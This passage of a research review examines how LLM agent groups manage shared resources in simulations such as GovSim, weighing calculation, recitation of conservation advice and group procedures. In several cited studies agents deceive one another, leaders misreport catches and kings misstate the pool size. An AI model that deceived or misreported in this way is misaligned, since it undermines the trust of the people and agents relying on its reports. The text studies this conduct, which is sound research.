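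Surprisingly, the hint also raised the catch of GPT-4o's agents, which didn't need it to survive. Each agent's catch in the fishery rose from 71 tons a year to 117, or from about six tons a month to nearly ten. Curvo and colleagues found almost the same rise, from 71 tons to 116. If the agents had already been fishing up to a limit they had calculated, the hint should have changed little. They may have known the limit but kept a safety margin because they couldn't be sure what the others would take. In that case, the hint may have removed the need for a margin, since all five agents now had the same number in memory. The simpler explanation is that they survived on a cautious guess and began to fish at the limit only after the hint told them what it was.

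### What talking adds

One of the five agents might also work out the limit and announce it, so that the other four only have to agree. Piatti and colleagues tested how much conversation matters by removing it for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs.

When agents could not talk to each other, the share of harvests that counted as overuse rose by about 22 percentage points. The published formula compares each harvest with the whole group's limit, but the scores make sense only if the program uses one agent's share of that limit. For example, in a test by Curvo and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini agents each took 20 tons from a full lake, and overuse was scored at 100%.

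Survival changed much less. It fell by about one month on average, which was not statistically significant, and in the fishery it didn't fall at all:

| Model, fishery only | Survival with talk | Survival without talk | Overuse with talk | Overuse without talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 0.4% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 0.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 months | 10.5 months | 18.8% | 38.9% |
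| Qwen-110B | 6.6 months | 10.2 months | 28.5% | 25.7% |

A group can survive a fair amount of overuse because one agent's large catch does no harm when the others take less. If one fisher takes 14 tons and four take six each, the total is 38 tons, and a full lake recovers completely.

The silent fishery runs are some of the better evidence for the calculation view, since each agent had to choose a catch without hearing anyone else's proposal, but agents that were merely cautious would have produced the same results. Results from the other two scenarios are more mixed. Without conversation, Claude 3 Opus groups in the pasture lasted only 2.3 months instead of 10.2, and overuse rose from 10% to 79%. The same model could calculate the pasture's limit every time, but on its own it chose a safe harvest in only 13% of problems. Conversation may have prompted its agents to consider the limit when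 they wouldn't have done so themselves. In the river scenario, however, its groups lasted longer without talking.

Piatti and colleagues also examined what the agents said. They had GPT-4-turbo sort each remark into one of eight categories, which they then combined into three groups:

- Information: sharing facts, pointing out problems and proposing solutions.
- Negotiation: persuading, seeking consensus and disagreeing.
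- Relational remarks: excusing one's behavior and punishing others.

As a check, one of the researchers labeled 100 random remarks by hand and agreed with GPT-4-turbo on 72% of them.

Negotiation was the most common kind of talk. The paper reports it as 54% of remarks in one place and 62% in another, and its detailed results average 62%. Relational remarks made up about 1%. The categories don't distinguish a limit that an agent calculated from one it made up. "Half of 100 is 50, so let's take ten each" and "let's take eight each to be safe" could both count as proposing a solution.

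The limits agents agreed on are more useful evidence. Piatti and colleagues report that agents in most conversations agreed on a cap at or below the sustainability threshold, but they don't say how many caps were exactly at it. A cap exactly at the threshold, especially in a depleted lake, would be hard to explain without a calculation. A lower cap, like Kate's 40 tons, may or may not come from one. GPT-4-turbo's agents tended to argue for catching less than the lake could support, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain at least some of these lower caps.

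### Reasoning models that free-ride

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against the idea that calculation leads to restraint. If it did, reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, should be good at sharing. The study found nearly the opposite in a public goods game, in which players pay into a common fund instead of taking from one.

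Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two institutions, one of which let its members reward or punish each other. Each agent then decided how many tokens to contribute to its institution's fund. The program multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members, regardless of how much each had contributed. Members of the sanctioning institution got 20 more tokens to spend on sanctions. For each token spent, a member could give another member one token or take away three.

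| Model | Average contribution, of 20 tokens | Share of choices at 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The five lowest contributions all come from reasoning models. An o1-mini agent explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Within o3-mini, however, the average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, so the table doesn't show that more reasoning always makes agents less cooperative. Free-riding was still most common at o3-mini's highest setting. The results for that setting and for o1-preview each come from a single run.

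The result weakens the claim that better reasoning produces cooperation in general, but it weakens the claim about fisheries less, because the two games reward different behavior. In the token game, if all seven agents join the same institution, a contributed token grows to 1.6 tokens, of which the contributor gets back only 0.23. Apart from any sanctions or influence on the others, contributing always loses tokens. Each round starts with a fresh 20 tokens whatever happened before, so there is no stock to protect and no threshold to find. The agents also couldn't talk, and their prompts set no goal.

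Overfishing a lake reduces catches in later months. Suppose five fishers each take a tenth of the stock every month, which keeps the lake full. One month, one of them takes 20 tons instead of ten. The other four take their usual 40 tons in total, so 40 tons remain and grow to 80. If everyone then goes back to taking a tenth, the lake stays at 80 tons and each fisher catches eight tons a month instead of ten. The fisher who overfished gained ten tons once but loses two tons every month afterwards, so the gain is gone after five months. A selfish agent that plans far enough ahead therefore has a reason to hold back, if it expects the others to keep to the rule.

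So o1-mini's agents may have calculated quite well. They worked out that free-riding was best for themselves in a game that rewards it, and they chose to free-ride. When agents fish from a shared lake, the same skill could lead to restraint or overfishing, depending on how far ahead an agent looks and what it expects the others to do.

The prompt can affect how much weight a model gives to long-run payoffs. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested small reasoning models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better over time by cooperating. The models tended to favor immediate payoffs. When the researchers added a brief reminder to maximize the total payoff across all rounds, several became more willing to cooperate with partners who cooperated. GovSim's prompt already sets a similar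 long-run goal, so a reasoning model that free-rides in the public goods game may behave quite differently in GovSim's lake scenario.

Direct evidence from commons games is still limited. The equal-power game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* includes two reasoning models from OpenAI. Groups of o3 agents survived all five runs, while groups of o4-mini agents survived only two. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which don't use extended reasoning, survived all of theirs. An agent also gives up unusually little by showing restraint in this game. Each dollar it takes earns it a third of a point, but each dollar left in the pool immediately earns every agent a quarter of a point. This makes o4-mini's failures harder to explain as sensible selfishness. The failures suggest that extended reasoning doesn't reliably lead to restraint, even when the rules favor it. Rehm also tested extended reasoning, but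 in groups that wrote their own laws.

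## The view that agents repeat human conservation advice

Agents could also sustain a lake's fish stock without working out how much they can safely catch. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many warnings about overfishing. An agent that reads about five fishermen sharing a lake may recognize a familiar story and repeat its lesson, which is to take less and leave some for later. That advice is often enough to sustain the stock when the fish population doubles every month.

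Gupta and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why they built their own simulation. Most earlier commons games show agents exactly how their choices affect their rewards, and models can learn simple ways of cooperating in such games during training. When rewards are visible, a model may therefore repeat behavior from its training text, which an experimenter could mistake for reasoning.

GovSim is open to this objection because its prompts state the capacity, the doubling and the income per ton. Newer models may even have been trained on the GovSim paper, which has been public since 2024 and gives ten tons per fisherman as the sustainable catch. Recalling that number could explain some of the improvement since then, but not why GPT-5.4 Mini's agents settled on seven tons in Rehm's fishery.

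### Advice that doesn't fit the lake

The best evidence for this view is advice that would be sensible in a real fishery but makes no sense in the simulated one. For example, Kate proposes cutting the group's catch to 40 tons because leaving more fish to reproduce "could lead to a healthier fish population". But the 51 tons the group had left were already enough to refill the lake to its limit of 100 tons. If the group left 60, the lake would still refill only to 100, and each fisher would earn $8,000 a month instead of $10,000. A lower cap does protect the lake if someone overfishes, a risk John had just mentioned, but Kate doesn't give that as her reason.

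Such caution was typical of GPT-4-turbo's agents. Piatti and colleagues print a sample prompt in which one of the agent's memories goes further, reminding it to think about a "collective fund for lake conservation" and how much each fisher could contribute. Agents in GovSim can only fish and talk, so they have no way to pay into a fund. The idea presumably comes from human writing about fisheries.

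Conservation rhetoric is general language about sustainability that sets no limit derived from the resource at hand. An agent's use of this language doesn't show that it determines how much the agent harvests. A better test is to change the story while keeping the arithmetic the same. An agent that calculates should behave the same way in every story, while an agent that repeats advice should do well only in stories that come with useful advice.

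### One calculation in three stories

GovSim's own scenarios provide such a test, and most of the stronger models fail it. GPT-4-turbo, for example, survived every fishery run but no pasture run. Piatti and colleagues attribute the difference to the pasture and river scenarios involving two variables instead of one.

If that is right, models should also find it harder to calculate the limit in those two stories. The separate reasoning tests make it possible to check:

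| Model and test | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, calculates the threshold | 97% | 86% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, chooses a safe harvest | 53% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Opus, calculates the threshold | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus, chooses a safe harvest | 35% | 13% | 10% |
| Qwen-110B, calculates the threshold | 94% | 13% | 59% |
| Qwen-110B, chooses a safe harvest | 45% | 15% | 15% |

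The explanation fits Qwen-110B, whose threshold score collapsed in the pasture. It doesn't fit Claude 3 Opus, which found the threshold almost every time in all three stories but was much less likely to choose a safe harvest outside the fishery. GPT-4o falls in between, since its arithmetic got somewhat worse and its choices got much worse.

The runs with the universalization hint are even stronger evidence, because the hint gives agents the limit and leaves them nothing to calculate. Groups of Llama-3-70B agents given the hint preserved the fishery and the river in every run, but used up the pasture in the first month of every run. Groups of Claude 3 Haiku agents survived all five runs in the fishery, three of five in the pasture and none on the river. The hint's wording varies a little between scenarios, which may explain part of these differences. GPT-4o and Qwen-110B survived all 15 of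 their runs, so a stronger model can apply the limit in any of the three scenarios.

The story matters, but the pattern fits poorly with the recitation view too. The shared pasture is Hardin's own example and probably the best-known commons parable. If agents recognized the parable and drew its moral, they should do at least as well there as in the fishery. A defender could reply that Hardin's herders ruin their pasture, while writing about fisheries is full of quotas and catch limits, so an agent that continues Hardin's story would overgraze. That is possible, but Claude 3 Opus did best in the pasture, and if the view can be used to explain both results after the fact, it can't be used to predict either one.

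The ranking of the stories also depends on the prompt. Yuan and colleagues' Qwen3.5 agents did worst on the river with a standard prompt, but worst in the pasture with the structured one. If agents drew a fixed lesson from each story, changing the prompt shouldn't reorder the stories.

### Trash instead of fish

Curvo and colleagues changed the story more drastically. In their version, the agents share a house where trash piles up, and each decides how much to take out, which costs time and effort. If the trash reaches 100 units, the house becomes unlivable and the run ends. They describe the scenario as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, but the models did far better in it:

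| Model | Average survival with fish | Average survival with trash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 month | 12.0 months |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 month | 12.0 months |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 month | 12.0 months |
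| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 month | 11.0 months |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 month | 8.0 months |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 months | 0.0 months |

In the fishery scenario, three of the eleven models kept the lake's fish population alive in every run, while in the trash scenario, eight kept the house livable. Curvo and colleagues link this difference to loss aversion, the tendency to care more about avoiding a loss than making an equal gain. They also suggest that the models learned from human writing that people share and rotate household chores. Agents discussed taking turns in the trash scenario but never in the fishery.

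Much of the gap has a simpler explanation. The sustainability threshold is a maximum in the lake because the danger there is taking too many fish. In the house, the danger is removing too little trash, so the same threshold becomes a minimum if leftover trash doubles as leftover fish do. With 60 units in the house, for example, the agents must remove at least 30.

GPT-4o-mini's agents emptied the lake by taking 20 tons each. Five agents who each remove 20 units of trash can clear even a nearly full house. A model that always answers with a large number would fail with fish and pass with trash without understanding either problem. The two scenarios use the same numbers, but the safe amount is below the limit for fish and above it for trash, so even an agent that calculates perfectly shouldn't treat them alike.

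For the same reason, GPT-4o-mini's success doesn't show that it was following advice about chores. A fairer comparison would keep the arithmetic of the trash scenario but move it to a lake, for example by asking fishermen to cull an invasive fish that doubles every month. If GPT-4o-mini also passed that test, the household setting would explain little of its success with the trash.

Other details of the trash runs do suggest that the story shaped behavior. DeepSeek-V3's and GPT-4o's agents caught steady amounts of fish, but their trash removal fluctuated, with sudden drops that they corrected in later months. Some of this could be ordinary shirking, since removing trash is a burden and catching fish is a gain. The talk of taking turns is harder to explain by arithmetic, because the way trash grows doesn't require taking turns and fishers could do it just as well.

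### The fishery in Japanese

Curvo and colleagues also kept the fishing scenario and translated the prompts into Japanese. They chose the language because Japanese culture is associated with collectivist values, and they thought agents might cooperate more if the models had absorbed those values from Japanese text.

| Model | Survival, English | Catch per agent, English | Survival, Japanese | Catch per agent, Japanese |
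|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 months | 119.4 tons | 12 months | 85.8 tons |
| GPT-4o | 12 months | 71.3 tons | 11 months | 87.4 tons |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 month | 20.0 tons | 1 month | 21.4 tons |

The paper reports no significant difference in behavior with Japanese prompts, which seems fair for survival. GPT-4o survived one month less, although the caption to one of the paper's graphs says it survived all twelve. GPT-4o-mini still depleted the lake immediately.

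The catches did change, however. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3's agents went from almost exactly ten tons a month to about seven, while GPT-4o's went from six to nearly eight. Another table in the paper puts DeepSeek-V3's drop at 23 tons over the year instead of 34, but either is large. An agent that calculates the limit of this lake should get ten tons in any language. But the Japanese scores have no measure of variation between runs, and the program DeepL did most of the translation, so a clumsy sentence could be responsible.

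This also gives little support to the view that agents repeat human conservation advice. The translated prompts describe the same fishery without any Japanese customs or places, and warnings about overfishing exist in Japanese too.

### What a few words in the prompt can do

Experiments with simpler games help separate the effect of a story from the effect of the payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, gave models 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs but no story. On average, models chose the Nash equilibrium about 91% of the time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players betray each other at this equilibrium. Adding explicit payoffs to a realistic scenario also pushed models toward self-interest.

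This result complicates the warning about visible rewards, because here the rewards led to selfishness instead of learned cooperation. But the models could still be reciting. The prisoner's dilemma is a textbook problem, and defection is the textbook answer for a single round, so a model would defect whether it calculated the answer or remembered it.

A commons game that isn't about fish is more informative, because calculation favors restraint there. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* comes close to this with a pool of dollars, which most models preserved when the agents had equal power. Agents can evidently look after a resource that isn't a standard subject of conservation writing, although they give up unusually little by showing restraint in that game. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats informally tested five GPT-5.6 agents on a shared pool of tokens, the units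 of text they could still produce. The agents raced for the tokens and then cooperated in one run, but stole from each other in another. The pool refilled on a timer however much the agents left in it, so restraint couldn't make it grow.

Changing the story sometimes has almost no effect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their public goods game as a "community project" in which community members make investments. Their Llama agents' average contribution went from 18.71 to 18.79 tokens out of 20, and the researchers concluded that strategic calculation mattered more than phrasing. But the agents were already contributing nearly everything, so a friendlier story could not have raised the average much, and the researchers ran the rewritten version only once.

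Numbers in the prompt may matter more than its moral tone. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, asked seven models for a single decision in each of two games. "Framing" in the title means the wording of a suggested answer, not the story around the game.

In the extraction game, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. Each token is worth less as the group takes more. The group does best if everyone takes about 11.5 tokens, but self-interested players would each take about 18.4. In the contribution game, the group must raise 60 tokens or lose whatever its members contributed, so a fair share is 15.

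The researchers added a line to the prompt that showed the player's choice as already filled in, and a sentence saying the player could change it. They measured the suggestion's pull as the increase in the probability the model gave to that number. If a model gave 26 tokens a probability of 10% without the suggestion and 60% with it, the pull would be 0.5.

Averaged across models, every suggested extraction had a positive pull, including 26 tokens, which is neither the selfish choice nor the best one for the group. Wording that emphasized the player's freedom to choose reduced the pull in both games, while more directive wording increased it only in the extraction game. The same model could follow a suggestion closely in one phrasing and hardly at all in another. The two games differ both in their payoffs and in whether players take or give, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

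These results suggest that GPT-4o's agents may have copied their six tons a month from the worked example in GovSim's prompt instead of repeating anything from their training. However, Montero-Porras and colleagues switched off reasoning where they could and asked only for a choice, while GovSim prompts its agents to think step by step. An example is also a weaker cue than a suggestion, and DeepSeek-V3 was given the same example but took ten tons.

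### What agents say and what they catch

GPT-4-turbo agents argued for low limits in the fishery but caught about nine tons each per month, when a 40-ton cap would have allowed only eight. If they were only repeating conservation advice, their harvests should have been as cautious as their talk. Their catches were closer to the calculated sustainable limit than to what they recommended, so they may have based their harvests on a fairly accurate calculation and merely added the conservation rhetoric.

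In one of the trash runs, the gap was much wider. DeepSeek-V3's agents had agreed to remove at least 15 units each, but in the month of the sixth discussion they removed 7, 11, 10, 14 and 8. Most of them promised to do better, but the group then said that 15 had proved hard to manage, lowered the minimum to 12 and added a rota under which one agent would remove five extra units. In the printed conversation, no agent asks how fast the trash grows or how much they need to remove.

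The agreement also set a higher target than the house needed. Five agents removing 15 units each would remove 75 in total, but if the trash doubles, removing half of what is there keeps it from growing, and half is never more than 50 units. The agents didn't follow the agreement, and they didn't recognize that less effort was enough.

Researchers have used a different game to compare agents' messages with both the facts and the agents' later actions. It builds on a game that Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues gave to GPT-4o-mini agents in *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*. Players build up industry and armies, attack each other and draw on a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. In the earlier version, players with sustainable industry could create new biosphere, and the agents sent no messages. A few sentences of strategy in the prompt were enough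 to push groups toward constant war or ecological collapse.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues told agents that using green energy would regenerate the biosphere, when it only slowed the losses. Agents could announce whom they planned to attack, and the researchers compared these announcements with the agents' actions. Agents deceived each other even without permission to lie. When allowed to lie, they deceived each other more often, mainly by bluffing or naming a different target, and less by attacking someone they had promised to spare.

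Those announcements were about attacks, not harvests, so the rate of lying doesn't carry over to a fishery. But the study does give a reason to distrust talk as evidence of a norm. Agents also depleted the biosphere more slowly and lied less when they could see how much of it was left. Stock advice about saving the planet would be the same however much was left, so at least part of their restraint seems to have been a response to the resource itself. Their restraint can't have rested on an accurate calculation, because they had a false account of how the biosphere worked.

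### Why a change of wording doesn't prove recitation

Sensitivity to the story shows that agents don't apply one calculation reliably, but they may still have one. Claude 3 Opus could find the river's limit in nearly every test problem, yet its groups still ruined the river. Something about the story affected whether it used this ability. Missing advice is one possible cause, but a confusing unit or an unclear goal would have the same effect.

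People are also inconsistent in this way. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models play games with the same payoffs the same way when the descriptions differ. It takes its idea from an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, in which people cooperated at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market. Few would conclude that those people were repeating advice. A label can change what people expect from others, and a player who expects cooperation faces a different decision.

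A direct test of whether agents repeat human conservation advice would change a model's training text and keep the simulated lake the same. *Social Priors* comes close by training prosocial and antisocial versions of one model and running each 15 times in the GovSim fishery. But this training varies how cooperative the model is in general, not how much text about fish it was trained on.

An agent that repeats human conservation advice can also give a correct number. The agent whose memories include the conservation fund remembers that the community agreed on a maximum of ten tons per person, which is exactly the limit for a full lake. General advice to fish responsibly doesn't include that number, so the agents must have gotten it from the rules, from an even split of half the lake, or from a text that already gave the answer.

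These can be hard to tell apart, as in one conversation from the mixed groups of Curvo and colleagues. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents had caught ten tons each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent had caught 20. One of the DeepSeek-V3 agents, also called Kate, then explained that if everyone caught ten tons, 50 tons would remain and double to 100. The others agreed, two of them in nearly identical words.

Kate's arithmetic is right for a full lake, but the group had left only 40 tons, which grew to 80, so the limit for the next month was eight tons each. The agents kept to the agreement that came with her calculation. Four took ten tons and one took six, for a total of 46, and the lake shrank again to 68.

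## The view that group procedures decide the outcome

Agents affect a lake's fish stock only through their total catch. Five agents who all know the limit can still overfish if they disagree about who should hold back, while a group in which only one agent knows it can do well if the other four follow that agent's advice. On this view, survival depends more on how the group reaches an agreement and whether its members keep to it than on what each agent knows or says.

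Two earlier results fit this view. Llama-3-70B could calculate the limit, yet its agents emptied the lake immediately. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents sustained their lake even though the fifth member of their group began by taking 20 tons.

### Elections at the lake

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim's fishery. Eight agents share the 100-ton lake for up to six cycles, each with these phases:

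1. **Policy:** Each candidate writes an agenda that covers principles for sustainable fishing, quotas and enforcement.
2. **Election:** The voters read the agendas and choose a candidate. The one with the most votes wins.
3. **Harvest:** Every agent privately chooses a catch. Nothing forces anyone to respect the leader's quota.
4. **Discussion:** The leader sees the true catches, reports them to the group (truthfully or not) and opens the debate.
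5. **Reflection:** The agents note what they want to remember.

Four of the eight agents are candidates, and their prompts give them different attitudes to other agents' gains. Altruistic candidates put others first, prosocial ones want everyone to do well, individualistic ones care only about themselves, and competitive ones want to do better than the rest. The voters have GovSim's usual neutral instructions. For comparison, some groups have one fixed leader and others have none.

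The researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran every kind of group ten times with instructions to be honest and ten times with permission to deceive. They also tested groups of 20 with GPT-4.1, for 640 runs in all. The table gives average survival, out of six cycles, and the total catch:

| Model and instructions | No leader | Elected leader | Fixed prosocial leader |
|---|---|---|---|
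| GPT-4o, honest | 1.9 cycles, 118 tons | 4.5 cycles, 179 tons | 5.8 cycles, 221 tons |
| GPT-4o, may deceive | 1.9 cycles, 118 tons | 4.1 cycles, 168 tons | 5.2 cycles, 197 tons |
| GPT-4.1, honest | 3.5 cycles, 153 tons | 5.4 cycles, 178 tons | 6.0 cycles, 173 tons |
| GPT-4.1, may deceive | 3.4 cycles, 127 tons | 3.3 cycles, 133 tons | 5.0 cycles, 166 tons |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, honest | 5.9 cycles, 114 tons | 5.7 cycles, 213 tons | 6.0 cycles, 224 tons |
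| Gemini 2.5 Flash, may deceive | 5.2 cycles, 129 tons | 5.8 cycles, 206 tons | 6.0 cycles, 211 tons |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents, honest | 1.0 cycle, 100 tons | 5.6 cycles, 161 tons | 6.0 cycles, 173 tons |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents, may deceive | 1.0 cycle, 100 tons | 3.1 cycles, 134 tons | 4.0 cycles, 135 tons |

Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership increased survival time by 128.6% and social welfare, here meaning the total catch, by 55.4%. Their tables show smaller gains. Averaged over the eight rows, groups with elected leaders lasted 58% longer than leaderless groups (4.7 cycles against 3.0) and caught 43% more (172 tons against 120). These gains are still large, but they vary between groups. Honest Gemini groups survived about as well without a leader but caught roughly half as much, so leadership mainly got them to fish more. GPT-4.1 groups that were allowed to deceive gained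 almost nothing from having a leader.

Elections also look less important when compared with the last column, where groups with a fixed prosocial leader outlasted the elected groups in all eight rows and caught more in seven. The researchers report that groups with elected leaders survived 35% longer and caught 17% more than groups with fixed leaders, but the fixed-leader figures are averages over all four types of leader. Competitive leaders, whose groups usually emptied the lake in the first cycle, lower those averages a lot.

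Voting therefore helped mostly by keeping bad leaders out, as the researchers suggest. Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often got none. The choice wasn't hard, since some candidates openly stated their plans. One individualistic candidate, for example, promised in its agenda to "create divisions among the other fishermen".

The leaderless groups also had no altruistic or prosocial members, and because nobody wrote an agenda, they heard no proposal before their first harvest. Candidates read in the agenda prompt that the community should survive by fishing sustainably, and they have to say how they will allocate quotas. Leaderless groups of 20 emptied the lake in the first cycle, before any discussion. Letting these groups talk before the first harvest would show how much of the gain comes from having a leader.

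### What would fit a lake that regrows at random

After each harvest in this fishery, the program multiplies the remaining fish by a growth factor drawn uniformly between 1 and 3, instead of always doubling them. The agents know the range but must fish before the draw, so no quota can match the threshold every time. On a full lake, the threshold is zero at a factor of 1 and about 67 tons at a factor of 3. At the average factor of 2, it is 50 tons, or 6.25 tons for each of the eight fishers.

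Suppose they take those 50 tons. If the factor is 3, the lake refills and the growth beyond its capacity is lost. If the factor is 1, nothing grows and the next cycle starts with 50 tons. If everyone then takes 6.25 tons again, the lake is empty. A good draw can't make up for a bad one, because the lake can't hold the extra fish. Half of all draws fall below 2 and bring the lake back to 75 tons on average, while the other half fill it. The group will therefore find 87.5 tons on average, not 100.

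A norm fitted to this lake has to depend on the stock. A simple one is "always leave 50 tons in the water". After a growth factor of 3, the group can take 50 tons again. After a factor of 1, nobody fishes until the stock grows. The stock never falls below 50 tons, and the catch averages 37.5 tons a cycle, or 4.7 tons each.

The best amount to leave is slightly lower. If the group leaves s tons, with s between 33 and 100, the average stock in the next cycle is

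150 − 2,500/s − s/4.

Subtracting s gives the average catch, which peaks at about 38 tons when s is about 45. If the regrowth factor ranged only from 1 to 2, the best amount to leave would rise to about 58 tons, and the average catch would fall to 27. A norm would have to shift to that new amount to follow the change in regrowth.

The rule "Take half of what is there" slowly runs the lake down, although it looks equally cautious. The growth factors multiply over many cycles, so the long-run result depends on their geometric mean, about 1.91, rather than their ordinary average of 2. Half the stock times 1.91 is slightly less than the original stock.

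### The limits that leaders proposed

Faulkner and colleagues print eight agendas, and the two by altruistic candidates come closest to allowing for bad draws. One describes its catch limit as "a conservative estimate", and the other would adjust quotas after "a lower than expected regeneration factor". A few others rightly propose smaller quotas when the stock is low. But none works out a limit from the range of 1 to 3. The only figure is an example of 40 tons, or five tons each, which appears in two agendas.

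Forty tons is a sensible catch from a full lake because it leaves 60 tons, enough to refill the lake in two draws out of three. The figure may reflect a safety margin or just be a round number that divides evenly by eight. The prosocial candidate who used it also promised a limit that would let the lake refill completely by the end of the month, but with a factor of 1, only a catch of zero could do that. The candidate also planned to take the previous month's factor into account, though the draws are independent, so it doesn't help predict the next one.

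In one successful run, a group under a fixed prosocial leader kept a quota of five tons each from month to month and set up a working group to monitor regrowth and recommend changes. The quota was still five tons each when the sixth and last cycle opened with only 76 tons in the lake. Harvesting the full quota, 40 tons in total, would leave 36 tons, which would have to grow by a factor of more than 2.1 to return to 76. With a growth factor of 1, the lake would hold less than the next month's quota. The run counts as a success because it ended after that cycle.

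In another group, bargaining raised the limit. Julia, an altruistic leader, proposed 4.1 tons each. Jack had caught 20 tons the month before and wanted six. Most of the others supported him, and the group settled on 5.5. In the printed conversation they discuss income and compromise at length, but nobody says how many tons the lake holds.

Julia's odd-looking number may have come from a calculation, since half of a 66-ton lake split eight ways is about 4.1 tons. If the lake did hold 66 tons, harvesting 5.5 tons each would leave 22, and only the best possible growth draw would bring it back to 66. The procedure worked in the sense that everyone had a say and the group agreed, but it may have replaced a number based on the lake's stock with one that wasn't.

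### When one agent can take what the others leave

Rules about who may take what can matter even when nobody bargains. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* keeps the models and the doubling pool of $120 the same and changes only the power of one of the four agents. In the equal game, everyone chooses at the same time and may take up to $30. In the other games, three agents choose first, and the fourth sees what they took before acting. Each of eleven models played each game five times:

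| What the fourth agent may do | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| The same as everyone else | 52 of 55 | 11.7 rounds |
| Move last and take up to $30 (the "boss") | 36 of 55 | 9.5 rounds |
| Move last and take everything that is left (the "king") | 15 of 55 | 5.0 rounds |
| As the king, but also announce the size of the pool, truthfully or not | 7 of 55 | 3.7 rounds |

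The cap on the boss made a large difference to some models. GPT-5 groups survived every run with a boss but none with a king, when they lasted 3.8 rounds on average. The capped boss still took about $30 a round, while the three workers took about $9 each. The total of about $57 was sustainable because the pool could replace $60, though the division was very unequal.

Greedy kings acted against their own interests. In one run with GPT-4o, the three peasants took $12 each from a full pool, which left $84. The king took $15 and earned 22.25 points, 5 from its own catch and 17.25 from its share of what remained, and the pool refilled. Taking all $84 would have earned 28 points, a gain of 5.75, but nothing in later rounds, a loss of about 22 points per round. GPT-4o's king did take much more in round 12, reasoning that there was no future left to protect.

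Knowing the limit didn't prevent these collapses. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in every problem of a separate test, but as king it took 96% of what the others left, and its groups lasted one round. The result was the same when the researchers renamed the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A" and so on, so the model wasn't just playing a greedy monarch. Lying wasn't the main cause either. Kings in six of the models misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, but the further drop in survival was not statistically significant.

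This is good evidence that procedures affect survival, though the outcome also depends on the model when the rules are the same. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash preserved the pool in all five runs with an honest king. Survival under the cap is also weak evidence about norms, because the cap prevents the worst mistake whether or not the agents have worked out how much harvesting the pool can sustain.

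### Large groups and silent ones

Greed is also harder to restrain in a large group, because each member's excess does little visible harm. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups of up to 256 agents. Three models wrote strategies in plain language, some meant to serve the group and others only the player, and then turned them into code. In the commons game, a restrained player takes half of an equal share of the stock and a greedy one takes the full share. Whatever stock is left regrows logistically, at r = 2.

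If everyone shows restraint, a full stock stays full. One greedy player cuts the next round's stock by about 16% in a group of four but by only 0.8% in a group of 64, and everyone shares the loss. Players can see how many others showed restraint in the previous round but not who did, and they can't negotiate or vote.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who copied whichever combination of model and attitude earned more. In all three games they studied, selfish strategies came to dominate the larger groups, and total payoffs were low. The procedural view predicts this result for a group with no way to make an agreement, but the experiment didn't test whether adding a procedure would help.

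Small groups can sometimes manage without a group procedure. Yuan and colleagues' structured prompt helped silent agents preserve GovSim's resources. They also tested the prompt in a game where agents must either split up targets or all choose the same one. Agents given this prompt succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, compared with 71.1% for agents prompted to predict each other.

Titles alone didn't help two agents that had to pick different targets. When one was called "Leader" and the other "Follower", they never succeeded in the runs without random sampling. The labels didn't specify which targets belonged to each agent. Faulkner and colleagues' leaders, by contrast, had an agenda and usually a quota.

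### How a group can agree on the wrong number

A procedure that makes agents agree more readily will spread a bad number as easily as a good one. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* shows both effects by changing only the prompt's description of the agents' relations. Some prompts described the agents as liking, trusting or being open to influence from one another, and others described the opposite.

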